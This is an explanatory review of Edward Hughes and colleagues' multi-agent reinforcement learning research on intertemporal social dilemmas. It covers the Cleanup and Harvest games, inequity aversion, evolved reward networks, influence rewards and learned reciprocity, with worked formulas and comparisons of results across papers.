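# Edward Hughes's research on intertemporal social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning

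## Selfish learners and shared resources: the problem and the two games, 2017–2018

In an intertemporal social dilemma, each individual gains now by acting selfishly, but this leaves the whole group worse off later. A shared fishery is the usual example. Each boat earns more this season by catching more, but if they all do, few fish will soon be left. From 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built small video games with this structure, put learning AI agents in them, and looked for motives that would keep the agents from ruining the resource they depended on.

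Decades of fieldwork and laboratory experiments show that many groups manage to share a fishery sustainably or turn out for the yearly repair of an irrigation system, although classical rational-choice models predict that self-interested individuals will fail to do so. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) wanted to use learning agents to explain how such cooperation can arise from individual behaviour. At the time, agents that pursued only their own reward overused the resource in comparable tasks, and the methods that did produce cooperation had not worked robustly with more than two players.

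Hughes trained as a physicist, with a PhD from Queen Mary University of London on string theory and particle scattering, and then worked at DeepMind as a research scientist and research engineer. Foresight Institute's profile *Ed Hughes* lists him as chief scientist of Inherent, a London lab that builds AI for scientific discovery. He co-founded the lab, which launched publicly in May 2026 with $50 million in funding, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise*. Joel Leibo, also at DeepMind, co-authored the research on intertemporal social dilemmas throughout and was a lead author of the two 2017 studies it grew out of.

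### From matrix games to Markov games

Game theorists usually model a social dilemma as a matrix game, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and a table gives their payoffs. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real dilemmas extend over time. Fishing responsibly, for example, takes many small decisions over a season, and a person has to learn how to do it as well as decide to do it. The paper therefore treats cooperation as a property of an agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, rather than of any single action.

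Their agents acquire policies by reinforcement learning. An agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives numerical rewards from the game, and adjusts the neural network that stores its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. When several agents do this in one shared world, the formal setting is a Markov game. The game is always in some state, for instance the positions of all players and apples. Each player sees part of that state and picks an action, and the joint action determines every player's reward and, partly by chance, the next state. A matrix game is the special case with only one state. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of future rewards,

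$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth 37 percent of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away less than 1 percent.

Leibo and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether such a game is a dilemma. They trained some agents in conditions that made them peaceful and others in conditions that made them aggressive, matched them against each other, and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities that define a matrix-game dilemma, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. In one of their games, Gathering, two players collected apples and could temporarily knock each other out of play with a beam. Agents learned to use the beam heavily when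 apples were scarce and much less when apples were plentiful. More patient agents, with $\gamma$ closer to 1, were more aggressive, probably because a hit brings no immediate reward and helps only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, moved to twelve agents and to apples that regrow only near other apples. For about the first 900 episodes of training, the agents wandered about and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting and depleted the apples. At the low point they collected less than half as many per episode as they had when acting at random. Yields recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot each other. Each hit removed a player for 25 steps, and with fewer harvesters the apples could grow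 back. A single agent on a small map learned a nearly optimal and sustainable way of harvesting, so the algorithm could learn restraint, at least when the agent that held back also collected the benefit.

### Schelling diagrams and the 2018 definition

A payoff table is unwieldy for more than two players, since five players need a five-dimensional array. Hughes and colleagues instead used a graph from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Schelling wrote about choices, such as whether to wear a helmet in hockey, where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way.

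A Schelling diagram has the number of *other* players who cooperate along the bottom. One curve gives what the remaining player would earn by cooperating, and another what the same player would earn by defecting. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues used, the whole diagram consists of four points:

| Other cooperators | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
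|---|---|---|
| 0 (the other player defects) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (the other player cooperates) | 3 | 4 |

The defecting curve lies above the cooperating curve at both ends, so a player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, at the left end of the defecting curve, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating, at the right end of the cooperating curve. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player gains by changing course alone. With more players, the curves get longer. Perolat and colleagues drew them for twelve players who either used the beam or did not. Late in training, a player earned more by using the beam at every point on the curves, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it, but the group earned most when seven did not.

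The 2018 definition puts this into inequalities. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average payoff to cooperators, and $R_d(\ell)$ the average payoff to defectors, when $\ell$ of the $N$ players cooperate. A Markov game, together with one set of policies that count as cooperating and a separate set that count as defecting, is a sequential social dilemma when these conditions hold:

- $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$. Players do better if all cooperate than if all defect.
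- $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$. Cooperating along with everyone else beats being the one cooperator whom defectors exploit.
- Fear, greed, or both. Fear means $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for small enough $i$: when few others cooperate, defecting is safer. Greed means $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for large enough $i$: when most others cooperate, defecting is tempting.

The notation is a little loose. $R_c(0)$ can't be an average over zero cooperators, so it has to mean the payoff of a lone cooperator, and in the fear and greed conditions $i$ counts the other cooperators, as on the diagram. Under this reading, the Prisoner's Dilemma meets the definition, since 3 > 1 and 3 > 0, and it has both fear (1 > 0) and greed (4 > 3). The 2017 conditions for two players also required mutual cooperation to give a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other, but the 2018 definition omits this.

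For a dilemma to also be intertemporal, the policy that earns a player the most over every sufficiently short horizon of $k$ steps must be a defecting one, given any starting state and any behaviour by the rest of the group. Gathering fits this definition poorly, because an attack there takes time now and brings its benefit later. In an intertemporal dilemma, the selfish act is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later, so an agent that learns from recent reward is steadily encouraged to defect.

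### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built one game for each of two broad kinds of dilemma. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide something everybody shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each person has to resist taking too much of a shared resource that already exists.

The two games share most of their rules. Five players move about a grid for 1,000 steps, after which the game resets. Each player sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gives the playable area as 25 by 18 squares for Cleanup and 38 by 16 for Harvest, so a player sees at most half of the Cleanup area and little more than a third of the Harvest area. An apple is worth 1 point. Players can also fire a beam that fines whoever it hits.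 A hit takes 1 point from the player who fired and 50 from the target, and a miss takes none. Unlike the beam in Perolat and colleagues' work, this one leaves its target in the game, so agents can no longer save the orchard by removing harvesters.

In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares, counting only horizontal and vertical moves. The chance is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. If the neighbours stay in place, an apple with three or more of them returns after 20 steps on average, while an apple with only one takes about 200, a fifth of the episode. A bare patch stays bare until the episode resets. Cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, especially the few that link one patch to the next.

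In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away. On each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 percent of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Each episode starts with the river just past this threshold and no apples in the orchard, so nobody can earn points until a player walks to the river and uses a cleaning beam, which earns none. Meanwhile, the players who stayed in the orchard get first pick of the new apples.

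The appendix to the 2018 paper prints a growth formula in which apples increase with waste, which contradicts its main text and is presumably a slip. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the rule the right way round. In their version for artificial agents, which sets the threshold at 32 percent, the chance of an apple growing on a given step is

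$$0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F}{0.32},$$

where $F$ is the polluted fraction of the river.

Other researchers adopted both games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls them standard benchmarks and uses seven-player versions, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) still uses a form of Harvest.

### Are the games really dilemmas?

Harvest and Cleanup are too large for anyone to work out on paper which policies cooperate and what they earn, so Hughes and colleagues trained cooperators and free-riders by changing the rules for some agents. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing certain agents from picking apples where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing certain agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They then plotted the earnings as Schelling diagrams, which showed that both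 games met the definition of a social dilemma.

This is good evidence about the policies they trained, but it doesn't show whether a cleverer way of cooperating would have changed the curves. They argued for the intertemporal condition from the rules of the games and did not measure it. In Cleanup, that argument needs a small qualification because every policy earns nothing while the orchard is still empty, so defecting only ties for best in the first few steps. For a later version of Cleanup that people could play, Hughes and colleagues repeated the check and added a statistical test for a public goods dilemma, in which group members who clean more earn less than their companions, but groups that clean more earn more.

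### What selfish agents do

The baseline agent's reward in the 2018 experiments depends only on its own apples and fines. The agent learns with a standard algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which one output of the network predicts future reward and another chooses actions. When an action turns out better than predicted, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Each agent learns from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel. It has no model of the other players' goals or learning.

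Groups of these agents did not reach good outcomes in either game. In Harvest, a selfish agent picks apples as fast as it can. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) explains that a group of such agents soon exhausts the apples and ends the episode with a low return. An agent that held back would mostly leave apples for the other four.

In Cleanup, the selfish agents fail to keep the river clean. An agent earns nothing while cleaning, and others may collect most of the apples that result, so each agent does better by staying in the orchard as long as others clean. When they all learn to stay there, the river fills with waste and no apples are left to pick. By 2025, Hughes and colleagues had reported that most multi-agent learning algorithms, not just A3C, do not cooperate in Cleanup at all.

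Hughes and colleagues traced the difficulty to two obstacles. The first is collective action, where several agents have to change their behaviour together because one that changes alone loses out. The second is temporal credit assignment, or working out that a loss now came from something the agent did long before. The single agent that Perolat and colleagues trained suggests that delay alone need not prevent learning, though its map was small. In a group, each obstacle makes the other worse, since the agent that caused a shortage is only one of five affected by it, and the other four were changing their own behaviour in the meantime. The 2018 paper's remedy was to give agents a dislike of unequal rewards.

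### The aims, and the case against a group reward

Hughes and colleagues wanted to do more than stop selfish agents from ruining the orchard, which one could try to do by rewarding every agent with the group's total. They wanted to understand which built-in leanings of individual people (inductive biases, in the language of machine learning) make cooperation emerge in groups. They also wanted to build agents with the same leanings, in the hope that these would handle complicated social situations somewhat as people do. Behavioural economics and multi-agent learning could then inform each other, as neuroscience and reinforcement learning had done for fifty years.

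Given those aims, Hughes and colleagues did not regard a shared reward as a relevant baseline. Agents that all want to maximize the group total have no conflict to overcome, so studying them would not explain how cooperation arises among individuals with separate interests. They also had practical objections. The designer may not know every agent's reward, for instance because rewards are private. Agents trained on a group reward also become fitted to their particular teammates, which prepares them poorly for settings that mix cooperation with competition.

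Their remaining objection concerns learning, and it comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). When a whole team receives one reward, an agent often gets credit or blame for things its teammates did out of its sight. A shared reward can also produce a "lazy agent". Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Sunehag and colleagues saw the same problem in simple two-player tasks under a single central controller, where one agent did the work and the other stayed idle. They expected the problem to grow with the number of agents, because each agent would account for less of the reward.

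This last objection is weaker than it looks. Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward and largely solved the problem by using a network that learns to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Their method clearly outperformed both the central controller and fully independent learners. Hughes and colleagues themselves used a small group reward to get agents to clean for their Cleanup diagram. Rewarding agents for the group's total is a serious option for a designer who owns every agent and can see every score, and the 2018 experiments did not test against it.

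## Inequity aversion and evolved preferences, 2018

The dislike of unequal rewards comes from behavioural economics. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted to explain why people free-ride in some laboratory games but keep cooperating in others once they can punish free-riders, even though punishing costs them money. They assumed that some people are purely selfish, while others will give up money to make outcomes more equal. In a group of $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$ then has the utility

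$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i E_i - \beta_i G_i, \qquad E_i = \sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i}\frac{r_j - r_i}{N-1}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i}\frac{r_i - r_j}{N-1}.$$

The $\alpha$ term subtracts a penalty for each player who has more than $i$, which represents disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy. The $\beta$ term subtracts a penalty for each player who has less, which represents advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. Neither term depends on inequality among the other players.

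Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so $\beta \leq \alpha$, and they kept $\beta$ below 1. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a $\beta$ of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At a $\beta$ of 1, the same person would throw a dollar away to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other lose 1.25 dollars, which is how the model accounts for costly punishment. Behaviour in bargaining and public goods experiments suggests that some people are this envious.

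The formula needs one payoff per player, all known at the same time. In Cleanup and Harvest, players pick apples at different moments, so a comparison on any single step would make whoever has just eaten look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ helps set how fast old rewards fade. On each step, an agent receives its extrinsic reward $r_i^t$ minus the envy and guilt terms, with $e$ in place of $r$ inside the comparisons. Those two terms are its intrinsic reward. To compute them, every agent sees every player's smoothed reward on every step. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

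### A worked example

In follow-up work, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of smoothing, multiplying the old value by 0.975 on each step. If three of the five players each pick an apple every five steps and the other two get nothing, each apple picker's smoothed reward hovers around 0.2/(1 − 0.975) = 8, while the other two stay at 0.

A high earner is ahead of two players by 8 each, 16 in total, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 per step. A low earner is behind three players by 8 each, 24 in total, so envy reduces its reward by 5/4 × 24 = 30 per step.

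A guilt penalty of 0.2 cancels an apple picker's entire reward, which is also 0.2 per step. The picker could reduce the penalty by eating less, but cleaning the river works better because it also grows apples for the players who are behind. Fining one of those players would increase the guilt by putting that player further behind.

The low earner's penalty of 30 is much larger than anything it could gain from apples. Cleaning could increase the penalty if the new apples go to the three players who are already ahead. Fining one of them reduces it at once. The 50-point loss takes the target's smoothed reward from 8 to −42. The low earner's envy penalty falls from 30 to about 24, and then towards 20 as the 1-point cost of firing fades from the low earner's own smoothed reward. If the target keeps picking at its usual rate, its smoothed reward takes about 70 steps to return to zero. An envious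 agent therefore has a strong reason to fine whoever is ahead, and in Harvest that is often the player who picks fastest.

### What the agents did

In Cleanup, guilt produced cooperation without any punishment. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's collective return rose well above that of the selfish baseline. Envy brought no such improvement. Hughes and colleagues point out that a fine may push an agent to try something new but does not make cleaning more attractive.

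In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. The gap between players there depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to hold back. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, and the apples lasted longer. But each fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the groups lost a great deal of reward this way. Hughes and colleagues compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also punish wastefully.

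In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give the inequity-averse agents' collective reward as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for their own selfish A3C agents. Like Hughes and colleagues, they left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because four harvesters deplete the orchard less than five, so the group scores well by accident.

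Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents behaved like people in a simpler setting, the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Most people give between 10 and 50 percent, although a selfish person would give nothing. In the grid versions, two agents sat in separate rooms with apples and a button. In one version, the button sent an agent's own uneaten apples to the other room, and guilty agents pressed it. In another, it removed a richer player's apples, and envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press either button and didn't.

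The Cleanup result has held up better than the Harvest one. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In Cleanup, five such agents earned 964 points together, against 248 for plain PPO. The guilt weight had to be small because agents with a large one harvested nothing. This may be because, as in the worked example, doubling $\beta$ to 0.1 would penalize an apple picker by 0.4 per step, twice what it earns. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. Three inequity-averse agents earned 820, but seven earned only 345, hardly more than the 313 earned by seven plain PPO agents.

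In a seven-player version of Harvest, the inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points, against 211 for plain PPO. Only the fining beam can produce a negative total, so the agents must have been firing at one another. The 95 percent interval extended 4,576 points either side of the average, so a few very bad runs may account for most of the low score. The set-up also differed from the 2018 experiments in group size, algorithm and how much of the map each agent could see. The result still suggests that envy can lead to mutual punishment as easily as to useful policing.

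### Delaying the intrinsic reward

Hughes and colleagues argued that inequity aversion eases both obstacles to cooperation. For collective action, guilt makes defecting less rewarding, and envy leads cooperators to fine defectors. The fines matter most while an agent is still learning to free-ride, because its early attempts are clumsy and the small gains may not outweigh the fines. For temporal credit assignment, inequity aversion gives agents an earlier signal of harm. Stripping an orchard hurts the group much later, but it immediately creates a gap between the greedy player's rewards and everyone else's.

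Hughes and his colleagues tested the early-warning idea by delaying the intrinsic reward. With the delay, guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy produced effective policing only when the penalty coincided with the overharvesting.

If inequity aversion worked only by changing each policy's total reward over an episode, delaying the penalty should make little difference, at least for an agent that could trace the penalty back to its cause. These agents couldn't, so much of the benefit must come from the timing. The test doesn't show how much of the damage comes from losing the prompt signal and how much from receiving a misleading one. For instance, an agent that has moved from the orchard to the river would receive the guilt for its time in the orchard while it is cleaning, and might learn to avoid cleaning.

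### Why each motive suits one game

The appendix to the 2018 paper explains the pattern with Schelling diagrams of short-term payoffs. It swaps the two letters, using $\alpha$ for guilt and $\beta$ for envy. In the main text's notation, the argument starts from a large group in which a cooperator earns $c$ in the short term and a defector earns $d$, with $d > c$. If $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate, the average payoff is $\bar R = d - (d-c)\,x/N$. Guilt leaves cooperators alone, since they are never ahead, but lowers a defector's payoff to

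$$d - \beta(d - \bar R) = d - \beta(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

This falls below $c$ once $x/N$ exceeds $1/\beta$. Cooperating is the better choice even in the short term, and can sustain itself, only when the share of cooperators is above that threshold. Guilt therefore sustains cooperation only if early learning happens to produce several cooperators, which Hughes and colleagues say is the case in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

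With $\beta = 0.05$, this threshold is one half because the agents compare smoothed rewards. At a smoothing factor of 0.975, a steady income builds up to 40 times its value per step, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 on smoothed rewards acts like a $\beta$ of 2 on income. Without smoothing, the threshold would be 20 times the population. In the worked example, two of an apple picker's four companions had nothing, and guilt exactly cancelled its income. By this calculation, the successful agents' effective $\beta$ was well above 1, the maximum that Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible for people.

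Envy lowers a cooperator's payoff too, so it can help only through fines. Suppose envy and the resulting fines together cost a cooperator $\alpha_C(\bar R - c)$ and a defector $\alpha_D(\bar R - c)$, where $\alpha_D$ is larger because fines fall mainly on defectors. Cooperating then pays more as long as

$$\frac{x}{N} < 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha_D - \alpha_C}.$$

If the difference between the two weights is greater than 1, some players cooperate, but never all of them, because the gap that triggers the fines shrinks as defectors become rarer.

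This explanation depends almost entirely on fines falling mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Avoiding a policing agent in Harvest can itself mean harvesting less, and agents that fine others tend to avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. The explanation also requires policing to emerge in the first place, which they say can happen when agents learn to defect first, as in Harvest, but not when they learn to cooperate first, as in Cleanup. The theory assumes this order of learning, so it accounts for the results but could not have been used to predict them without knowing what agents learn first in each game.

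### Limits of the hand-made preference

Hughes and colleagues admit that guilty agents are quite exploitable, so cooperation lasts only if the whole group is guilty. Agents feel guilt only when they are ahead of others. A selfish player who gets rich in the orchard feels none, and its wealth causes none in the others, so it lives off their cleaning. Fehr and Schmidt had found a similar weakness in theory. Under certain conditions, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equity.

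Researchers also have to choose how many agents in a group are guilty, envious or selfish, and the right mix depends on the game. Hughes and colleagues expected the mix to matter most when players' positions differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Fairness over Equality*, using a ten-player version of Harvest in which half the agents got 0.5 points per apple and half got 1.5. The agents with the lower reward fell behind however they behaved, and the envy penalty became so large that they stopped moving. Comparing each agent's reward with its own past range, along with other changes, got both groups to take part again.

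Another limit is that the agents respond to past outcomes, not predictions, which can mislead them when luck plays a large part. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2026) bases fairness on expected future returns instead. This makes sense in Cleanup, where an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor although apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a view of the whole map, had them estimate each other's rewards and added a forecast of future reward, and the collective return in Cleanup doubled. With the original 15-by-15-square window, however, adding the forecast destroyed cooperation. Even agents that saw each other's true rewards earned nothing with the forecast, compared with 573 points without it.

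### Evolving the preference

The 2018 inequity-aversion paper left open whether such a preference could evolve. In the follow-up led by Jane Wang, with Hughes as second author, Wang and colleagues stopped choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and let a process modelled on natural selection find the intrinsic reward. Each agent had a policy network, which learned by reinforcement learning as before, and a much smaller reward network, which computed the intrinsic reward

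$$u = \mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ lists the five players' smoothed rewards, starting with the agent's own, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has two hidden nodes and 14 parameters, which only evolution changes.

The population had 50 agents, and 500 games ran in parallel with five agents in each. The training procedure kept a running average of each agent's return (apples minus fines). It replaced agents that did badly with copies of agents that did well, and made small random changes to the copies. The copies also inherited what the originals had learned.

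Wang and colleagues compared individual and shared reward networks. An individual network belonged to one agent and spread if that agent's return was higher. Shared networks evolved in a separate population. All five players in an episode used the same shared network, which spread if their combined return was higher, while policy networks still spread according to individual return.

They also varied how they grouped agents. Random matching put any five agents together, while assortative matching grouped cooperators and defectors separately. Assortative matching ranked agents in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average.

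| Reward network | Matching | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | Assortative | no improvement | no improvement |
| Individual | Random | no improvement | moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | very high | very high |
| Shared | Random | as high as hand-made inequity aversion | as high as hand-made inequity aversion |

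Individual networks with random matching failed in Cleanup because selection removes any network that makes its agent clean the river. Such an agent gets a lower return than the players who stay and eat, a problem familiar from evolutionary theory. Assortative matching solves this by letting cleaners benefit from each other's work, but only if the agents also have a reward network. It also needs an accurate record of who cooperated, which is rarely available. Shared networks did as well without such a record.

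The evolved preference also seems less wasteful than hand-designed envy. In Harvest, groups with a shared network divided the apples very evenly and fined each other less than groups with individual networks. Equality was lower in Cleanup, where an unequal division of labour can be efficient. Wang and colleagues also tried predicted rewards as inputs, which generally gave worse and less stable results, probably because the reward network isn't useful until the predictions are accurate.

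The final weights suggest that the two games require different motives. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank to almost zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a simple motive was enough, with agents finding it rewarding when others got rewards. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too much.

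Neither solution looks much like inequity aversion. Envy and guilt depend on the difference between one's own reward and someone else's, but the weights on the players' smoothed rewards were mostly positive, so the hidden nodes mainly added those rewards up. In Harvest, two such sums with opposite signs could make a moderate group income more rewarding than a very high one, which would discourage stripping the orchard, though this is only one possible reading of the weights.

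### Does selection on group return bring back the group reward?

Wang and colleagues avoid some of the earlier objections to a shared reward. No policy network receives the group's total as a reward. The total only adjusts the 14 numbers of a reward network, slowly, through a running average that spans roughly a thousand episodes. Each reward network is also paired with many different policies, so it can't specialise in one set of partners.

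The motive that evolved in Cleanup, pleasure in other players' rewards, is close to what a shared reward would have given the agents directly. The method also needs everyone's rewards to be visible, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is rarely possible in real systems. All five players always have the same preference, so no selfish player can join the group and exploit it. Wang and colleagues liken a shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups holding it do well. Their experiment shows how selection could improve such a norm, but not how people who don't yet share it come to adopt it, which was a large part of what the programme was meant to explain.

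Jaques and colleagues tried the direct alternative in both games, giving each agent its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. A fraction of 0.85 worked best. Collective reward rose in both games but was divided extremely unequally. In every version of Cleanup that scored more than 20 points, at least one of the five agents had no positive return.

Mohamed and colleagues saw the same trade-off. In Cleanup, agents that also valued the average reward of the others earned a total of 1,530 points, against 964 for inequity-averse agents, but the poorest agent got nothing, compared with 96 points for the poorest inequity-averse agent. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues had called a group reward ineffective because it makes agents lazy. In this experiment, it produced the larger total, and the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning.

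## Reciprocity, influence, mixed preferences and reputation, 2018–2025

Inequity aversion and the evolved reward networks both depend on agents seeing each other's rewards. Jaques and colleagues, with Hughes as third author, gave agents extra reward for changing other agents' actions, which only requires agents to see what others do.

### A reward for influence

To calculate this reward, an agent estimates what a second agent would have done after each of the other moves the first could have made on a given step. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each move was, to describe how the second agent would behave if it took no account of the first. It then measures the gap between this average and the second agent's likely behaviour after the move the first agent actually made. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical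 and grows as they differ more. The reward is the sum of these gaps over all the other agents.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to stand still or walk towards an apple. A second agent follows with probability 0.9 if the first walks and 0.1 if it stands still, so it follows with probability 0.5 overall. When the first agent walks, it earns a reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the second agent were equally likely to follow in both cases, the reward would be zero.

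Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward. In the basic one, only some of the five agents sought influence, and the training program calculated it directly from the other agents' policies. In one Cleanup group, the only influencer learned to walk only when it was going after an apple, so agents that couldn't see the whole orchard could tell from its movements whether apples had grown. In the messaging version, every agent also sent one of a few symbols to the others on each step, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. In the prediction version, each agent learned to predict the others' next moves and used the predictions to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needed access to their policies.

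| Agents | Collective reward in Cleanup | Collective reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messaging | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, prediction | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the selfish agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games.

The influence reward counts any change in another agent's behaviour, whether or not it helps. In a small test game, one agent could release another from a box or simply eat apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while influence-seeking agents opened it in 88 percent of episodes, since a freed agent behaves very differently from a trapped one. Blocking another agent's path would presumably count as influence too, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. They argue that messages are safer, because a listener that learns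 only from the game's own rewards will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that responded to messages more often earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the argument depends on repeated contact, because a listener can't find out in a single encounter that a speaker is unreliable.

Part of the gain in Harvest could come from adding almost any extra reward, because an agent with a second source of reward has less reason to pick every apple and might harvest more slowly. Jaques and colleagues did not compare influence with an unrelated reward. The best evidence against this explanation is their messaging version, in which agents learned their movements from the game's rewards alone and the group still scored 951.

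The results may also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tried a related reward in both games with PPO and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome. But Heemskerk did not tune the algorithm's settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched through many settings and reported the best.

### Matching another agent's niceness

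Guilty agents clean the river even for a selfish player who never helps. Reciprocity is an obvious defence against such players. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. No single move in Cleanup amounts to cooperating, so in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Tom Eccles, Hughes and colleagues built agents that match how much good another agent does.

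Each group had one selfish "innovator" and four "imitators". On top of its game reward, an imitator received

$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{im}} - N_{\text{inv}})^2,$$

where $N_{\text{im}}$ is its own recent niceness and $N_{\text{inv}}$ is the innovator's. The penalty applies to being nicer than the innovator as well as to being less nice. Older actions count for less, so imitators eventually forgive.

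Eccles and colleagues measured niceness in two ways. The simpler measure, written by hand, counted the waste removed in Cleanup and, in Harvest, the apples left near each apple picked, up to three. For the other, each imitator trained a network to estimate how much the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward, then applied the same network to its own actions to judge their niceness. With this method, the imitator doesn't need to see anyone else's reward, but it still has to know the innovator's situation and actions.

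With either measure, groups with imitators cleaned and earned far more in Cleanup than selfish groups. The innovator sometimes went to clean the river and several imitators joined it, so cleaning was worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In Harvest, selfish groups picked apples, on average, 10 percent of the way through the episode, compared with 50 percent for a perfectly steady harvest. Groups with imitators also stripped the orchard early in training but recovered. They recovered sooner and earned more with the hand-written measure.

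The learned measure seems to produce much weaker reciprocity than the hand-written one. Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup and used it to estimate how strongly one agent affected another. The innovator's effect on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written measure but 0.35 with the learned one, not far above the 0.27 that selfish agents had on each other.

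Cooperation also lasted only while imitators were present. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup and let them keep learning, cleaning and rewards fell quickly. The innovator had learned that cleaning increased its reward when others copied it, so the copies learned to stop cleaning when no other agent imitated them.

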